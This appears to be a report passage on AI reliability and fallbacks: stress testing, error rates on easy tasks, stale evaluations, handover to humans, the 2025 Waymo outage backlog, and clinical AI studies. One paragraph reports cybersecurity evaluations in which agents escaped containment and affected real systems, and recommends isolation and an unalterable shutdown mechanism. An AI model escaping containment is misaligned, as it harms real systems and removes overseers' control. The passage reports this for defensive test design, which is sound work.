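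Testing the parts of a system separately is no substitute for testing them together. Suppose one agent misses 10% of errors and a second agent that checks its work also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. But two agents that use the same model may miss many of the same errors, and in the worst case the full 10% get through. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that the failures of such agents overlap strongly, and they advise against multiplying the separate failure rates.

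A stress test makes failures more common than they will be in use, so its failure rate isn't a forecast. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks normally and 60% when a tool is down, which happens in one task in 200. Its overall failure rate is

0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 60% = 2.3%

The 60% figure still matters if those failures are the serious ones. But the forecast requires an estimate of how often the tool goes down, which the test can't provide.

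Provoking failures in a capable agent is also riskier than switching off a server. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations, run with the usual safeguards reduced or turned off, in which agents escaped containment and affected real systems. To keep test failures small, they recommend isolating the test environment, blocking all network access except to approved targets, and having a shutdown mechanism the agent can't alter.

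### Whether easy tasks form a safe region

Giving a system only easy tasks may not keep it away from the boundary. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), an earlier *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and other colleagues, tested several families of models and found no safe region, since the models made errors even on tasks that people consider easy. The newer models tested also avoided fewer questions than their predecessors and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

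Later results show low but nonzero error rates on many easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues identified five benchmarks that rated low on all of their demand scales. GPT-4o scored between 95% and 99% on four of them and 89% on the fifth, a set of questions about time. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys or the automatic grading. In METR's 2026 data, Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, also failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

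This is partly because people and models find different things difficult. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that leading models scored slightly below people on SimpleBench, a text-only test, although their abilities exceeded level 5 on every group of scales. A region that a person marks as easy can therefore contain tasks that are hard for the model.

A region based on measured results for one narrow kind of task is more promising. DeepSeek-R1 made errors on only 0.04% of the equation puzzles that needed a chain of three equations. But demonstrating such reliability takes many tests. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

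n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A developer needs about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.01%. The tests must also resemble the tasks that users will bring. Tests on 300 typed invoices provide little evidence about how the system will handle handwritten ones, even if a clerk finds both easy.

Current evidence supports treating easy tasks as safer, and some narrow groups of tasks as very safe, but it doesn't support assuming that a system never fails below a certain difficulty. Even at a 1% error rate, an agent that handles 10,000 payments a day would get about 100 of them wrong.

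### How a mapped boundary goes out of date

Test results describe the version of the system the developer tested. Pan and colleagues write that evidence "expires when the model, corpus, or tool chain changes", where the corpus is the collection of documents the system consults. They recommend recording every change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. A new model may handle larger batches of invoices but misread tool output that the old one read correctly. Updating the tool can cause the same failure even if the model stays the same.

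Users can make test results outdated even if the system stays the same. If an agent does well with 40 invoices, people may start giving it 70. The boundary is still between 60 and 61, but far more of the work now lies beyond it. Systems that save lessons from their own experience are even harder to keep track of, because they change without a release. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change such a system keeps as a new version that needs testing before anyone relies on it.

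If repeating the full set of tests after every change is impractical, tasks near the old boundary give the most sensitive check for a general change in ability. In Ge and colleagues' formula, a drop of 1 in an agent's ability lowers its success rate from 50% to 27% on tasks at its boundary, but only from 98% to 95% on easy ones. With 100 tasks of each kind, the first drop would be obvious, while the second could easily be due to chance. A sample of easy tasks is still necessary, because an update can break one simple function and leave everything else intact.

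Earlier test results are still somewhat useful when a change only recombines parts that have already been tested. Ge and colleagues predicted the results of new pairings of models and harnesses with an AUROC of about 0.93 on one benchmark and 0.92 on another. Using only each task's average success rate gave 0.85 and 0.84. The method needs earlier results for both the model and the harness, so it can't help with an entirely new model. It may also become less accurate as developers train models to work with a particular harness.

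### Surprises outside the tests

All these methods search within limits that somebody chose. Riccio and Tonella's driving simulation always had a clear day, a plain asphalt road and green grass on both sides. DeepJanus could vary the road's shape but not the weather, so it couldn't reveal failures in fog. Rating tasks on 18 scales can't reveal a demand that none of the scales describes, and fault injection tests only the faults that an engineer has already thought of.

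Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. A large enough sample will eventually include a rare event of a known kind, but it will never include what Woods calls a model surprise if the test generator can't produce it.

Large prediction errors can at least show where the designers' understanding is incomplete. Krsteski and Meyer compared the difficulty they predicted for each task with how difficult it proved for agents. Some tasks that were much harder than predicted turned out to be impossible or to have faulty grading, while unexpectedly easy ones could be tasks the models had seen in training. The same comparison on real work could reveal a demand that nobody had thought to rate, but only after the system had encountered it.

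## Fallback and handover when a system reaches its limit

Tests can't cover every surprise, so a system also needs something to fall back on when it reaches its limit. It can spend more computation on the problem, use a tool, pass the task to a stronger model, stop safely or call in a person. Any of these can extend performance beyond what the model can do alone, but only if something detects the trouble in time and the fallback is still available.

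### What each reserve requires

| Reserve | What a monitor must detect | How early | How the reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | The model's answers vary, so another attempt might succeed | Before anyone relies on the answer | The agent reaches its limit on time, money or text, or repeats the same mistake |
| A tool | The task has a form that the tool can handle | Before errors get into the tool's input | The tool crashes or returns wrong values |
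| A stronger model | The task is too hard for the first model but not for the second | Before the first model does something irreversible | Costs rise, usage limits apply, or both models make the same error |
| A safe stop | Continuing is more dangerous than stopping | While the system still has enough control and room to stop | No safe place to stop remains |
| A person | The person is likely to do better than the system | Early enough for the person to understand the situation and act | Too many requests arrive at once, or the connection fails |

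An agent that responds to every difficulty by reasoning for longer may use up its budget before it tries the tool that would have worked. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from longer reasoning on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight or more disks, though a short program solves them easily.

Time spent on one reserve also reduces the time left for the next:

latest useful handover = deadline − time to understand the situation − time to fix it

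Suppose an agent has an hour to repair a payment system. An engineer would need 10 minutes to read what the agent has done and 25 minutes to make the repair, so the agent has to call the engineer within the first 25 minutes. If it tries several more fixes and calls after 50 minutes, the engineer has enough time to read what it did but not to make the repair.

Access to a stronger model can also run out, though the risk is less obvious. Suppose a company sends every task to a model that costs $1 per task, and that model hands over the hardest 20% to one that costs $10 per task. The average cost is $1 + 0.2 × $10 = $3. If the incoming tasks change and the first model hands over 90% of them, the average cost rises to $10, and the stronger model receives 4.5 times as many tasks. A usage limit set for normal conditions could then block access to the stronger model when the company most needs it.

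Stopping works as a fallback only when the system has a safe state to stop in. A lorry that halts in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave two databases incomplete, so its developers need to build in points where it can pause or undo its work.

### How a shared disturbance saturates a human reserve

Suppose a company runs 2,000 driverless vehicles, and each sends a request for remote help once every ten hours on average. That makes 200 requests an hour. The company has 20 staff who take five minutes per request, so they can handle 240 an hour.

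This margin looks comfortable if the requests are independent. The number of requests per hour would then have a standard deviation of about 14 (√200), so demand would exceed 240 in only a few hours in every thousand. The company would record short waits and few problems.

Then snow covers the lane markings across the city, and every moving vehicle starts requesting help once an hour. Requests jump to 2,000 an hour. The staff can handle only 240, so they are now saturated, in Woods's terms, and the backlog begins to grow by 1,760 an hour.

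The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting vehicle makes no new requests. If B vehicles are waiting, the others make 2,000 − B requests an hour, so

growth of the backlog = (2,000 − B) − 240 = 1,760 − B vehicles per hour

Starting from no backlog, the number waiting after t hours is

B = 1,760 × (1 − e^(−t))

| Time since the snow began to cause trouble | Vehicles waiting | Wait for the next vehicle that asks |
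|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 167 | 42 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 389 | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 693 | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,113 | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1,522 | 6 hours 20 minutes |

The backlog levels off at 1,760, when only 240 vehicles are still moving. The staff answer as many requests per hour as before, but 88% of the fleet is stopped.

Recovery is also slow. If the snow melts after an hour and vehicles go back to asking once every ten hours, clearing the backlog of 1,113 requests takes about 13 hours. In normal conditions, the staff can handle only 40 more requests an hour than they receive, though they gain some extra capacity during the backlog because waiting vehicles make no new requests.

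Keeping up with 2,000 requests an hour would take 167 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A supervisor could instead answer the shared question once, by sending every vehicle a rule for driving on snow-covered roads. If this removed nine requests in ten, demand would return to normal.

The supervisor has to act quickly, but the warning is easy to detect. Normal demand averages 3.3 requests a minute, and if requests are independent, a minute with 15 or more occurs less than once in nine months. During the snow, the average is 33 a minute. An alarm set at 15 would almost certainly sound in the first minute, when about 30 vehicles are waiting. Real requests bunch together at rush hour, so the alarm would need a higher threshold in practice, but the jump in demand is large enough to allow one.

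### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put Waymo's driverless taxis in a similar position. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The failure affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

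Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go and waits for the answer, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On the day of a power outage, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

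Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version. Together, the two accounts give the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's vehicles detect the first dark signals and have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
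| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo vehicle delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless vehicles |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. More than 96% of these ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and in the rest, someone had to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was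 the number of stops, not vehicles.

The main weakness was therefore the cars' requests for confirmation, not their ability to handle dark signals. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages. With a larger fleet and a larger outage, they stopped cars that could probably have continued.

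The other reserves came under strain at the same time. When a vehicle blocked the road, emergency workers had to call a special Waymo hotline. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters and police could move some vehicles themselves, but the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. Several reserves give less protection if one event can exhaust all of them.

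The problem with the hotline had already shown up in a smaller incident in June 2025, when San Francisco's dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the trouble only after the mayor sent a text message. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that in December the mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road.

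Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, since a car needs somewhere to go and a clear route there. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

San Francisco acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its staff were too busy to record everything.

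#### When to stop asking for help

A vehicle's threshold for asking should depend on how long it will have to wait. Take the scoring scheme for abstention, with 1 point for a success and a penalty of λ for a failure. If asking for help costs w points because of the delay, a system should act on its own when its chance of success p satisfies

p > (λ − w) ÷ (1 + λ)

With a failure penalty of 9, a 2-point penalty for waiting lowers the threshold for acting without help from 90% to 70%. A system with a fixed threshold of 90% requests help too often once a queue has formed, and each request makes the queue longer.

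Lowering the threshold allows more failures, which may be unacceptable at a busy crossroads. Better information can raise p instead. Waymo's changes mostly take this approach. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces requests. Waymo also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner.

These changes make the fleet more robust to another power cut. An earthquake might also block roads and damage the phone network, and a label for blackouts wouldn't help a car deal with either. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

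Outsiders can't easily judge how much reserve capacity Waymo has. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At a hearing in San Francisco two weeks later, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet or to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

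### Automation that hides trouble and hands over late

A backup can be ready and still fail because it is called on too late. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents to trace how the automation's behaviour helped or hindered the crew. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings. One automated system can obscure another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft reaches an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. Difficulty managing the automation can also lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

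Suppose ice on one wing forces an autopilot to use another 5% of its available control every minute to keep the aircraft level, and it disconnects at 100%. A warning at 60% would give the crew eight minutes to understand the problem and leave the icy air. Without a warning, they would have to supply the full correction themselves as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

However, Rayo and colleagues also found that false alerts can lead crews to take inappropriate actions, and that too many alerts can hide the ones they need for a diagnosis. Some malfunctions occur in busy phases of flight, when the crew have less time to work out what is wrong. All 18 cases were incidents or accidents, so they can show how a handover fails but not how often automation handles a disturbance successfully.

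AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* describes a proposal that an autopilot get the pilot's acknowledgement before it disconnects, instead of warning the pilot afterwards. This would prevent a crew from discovering too late that they are flying the aircraft. But the autopilot would have to request acknowledgement before it reached the limit of its control. In the icing example, if it sent the request at 100% of that limit, it could not hold the aircraft level against further ice while it waited for a reply.

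The content of the warning matters too. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* recommends that a flight-deck display show the automation's state and current targets, its limits in achieving them, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. A software agent could give an engineer much the same information by listing its goal, the changes it has made, the checks that failed, its remaining budget and how to undo its last action. If it only said "I need help", the engineer would have to reconstruct all this from the record.

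### When the system misleads its human backup

People may also give bad advice or fail to notice that the system is wrong. In 2026, Senator Edward Markey investigated remote assistance at seven operators of driverless vehicles. All seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on that claim.

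A large experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, examined the opposite problem, in which an AI system gives a person bad advice. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

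The participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

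A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how well participants told the two groups of patients apart. Suppose that without AI they gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would remove it, and a 120% loss would leave the emergency patients rated 0.6 points lower than the others.

An average over all cases could hide this danger. At the midpoints of the two ranges, correct predictions improve performance by 60% and misleading ones reduce it by 108%. If every prediction were one or the other, AI help would raise average performance as long as fewer than 36% were misleading (60 ÷ (60 + 108)). A hospital that checked only the average might approve a tool that erased its nurses' ability to recognise emergencies in a third of cases.

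Explanations did little to prevent the harm. Adding annotations to the predictions didn't significantly change the results, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, yet nurses using it did not reliably recognise when it was wrong. Unlike the failure of the human reserve in San Francisco, this one did not involve a queue of requests, because the nurses were available for every case. Most participants were students looking at historical records, so the size of the effect might differ for experienced nurses who can examine the patient and ask a colleague.

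### When referral makes the combined system safer

Handover can still be useful despite these failures. If a system refers the right cases to people, the two together can make fewer errors than either would alone.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 60 wrong, while a doctor who read all of them would get 100 wrong. The 200 scans on which the model is least confident contain 45 of its errors. The doctor reads only those 200 and gets 20 wrong.

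errors of the combined system = 15 on scans the model keeps + 20 on scans the doctor reads = 35

The doctor reads a fifth of the scans, and total errors fall well below both 60 and 100. This works because the doctor is better on the referred scans and the model is better on the rest.

| Change to the example | Errors on scans the model keeps | Errors on scans the doctor reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
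| None | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| The model's confidence is uninformative, so it refers 200 scans at random | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| The referred scans are hard for the doctor too | 15 | 50 | 65 |

In both altered cases, referral makes the combined system worse than the model alone. The first case is a concern for language models, which are often poor at predicting which tasks they will succeed at. The second could occur if the doctor sees the model's wrong answer and adopts it. That is a reason to let the doctor judge a referred scan before seeing the model's answer, although the nursing study didn't test this.

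Some of the most encouraging results from practice come from hospitals that use AI to decide which patients need urgent attention. Nurses often notice small signs that a patient is getting worse, but a note in the patient's record may not prompt anyone to act. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, describes CONCERN, a warning system that calculates hourly risk scores from how often and when nurses check on each patient. The American Medical Informatics Association reports that a study in two large health systems found a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death and hospital stays that were shorter by more than half a day on average. The system depends on nurses' judgement and strengthens that signal instead of replacing it.

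*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a cohort study of 9,938 patients at one hospital, found that an AI-based intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share of patients whose care was escalated. Escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. This result is harder to interpret than a fall in deaths, because staff might call the team less often without patients being any healthier. But if earlier treatment did prevent emergencies, the warnings also left the team with more capacity for other patients.

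A larger study followed 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, where software checked patients' records every 15 minutes and alerted rapid response teams. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, so some of the apparent benefit probably came from differences between the groups of patients.

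In all three studies, the AI directed people's attention to patients already in their care. A model that hands over its own work near its limit has a harder task, because it must detect its own likely failure as well as danger to the patient. The studies support early, selective escalation, but they don't show that a model can decide when to escalate its own mistakes.

Even a useful warning system can overwhelm the people who respond to it. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* cites earlier studies in which filtering the alerts, for instance by specialist nurses, appeared essential to avoid overloading the rapid response team. Suppose a system raises 135 alarms, of which 40 are correct. If the nurses can safely dismiss two-thirds of the 95 false alarms, the team has to respond to about 72 alarms instead of 135. The hospital then has to make sure the nurses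 have enough time to filter the alarms.
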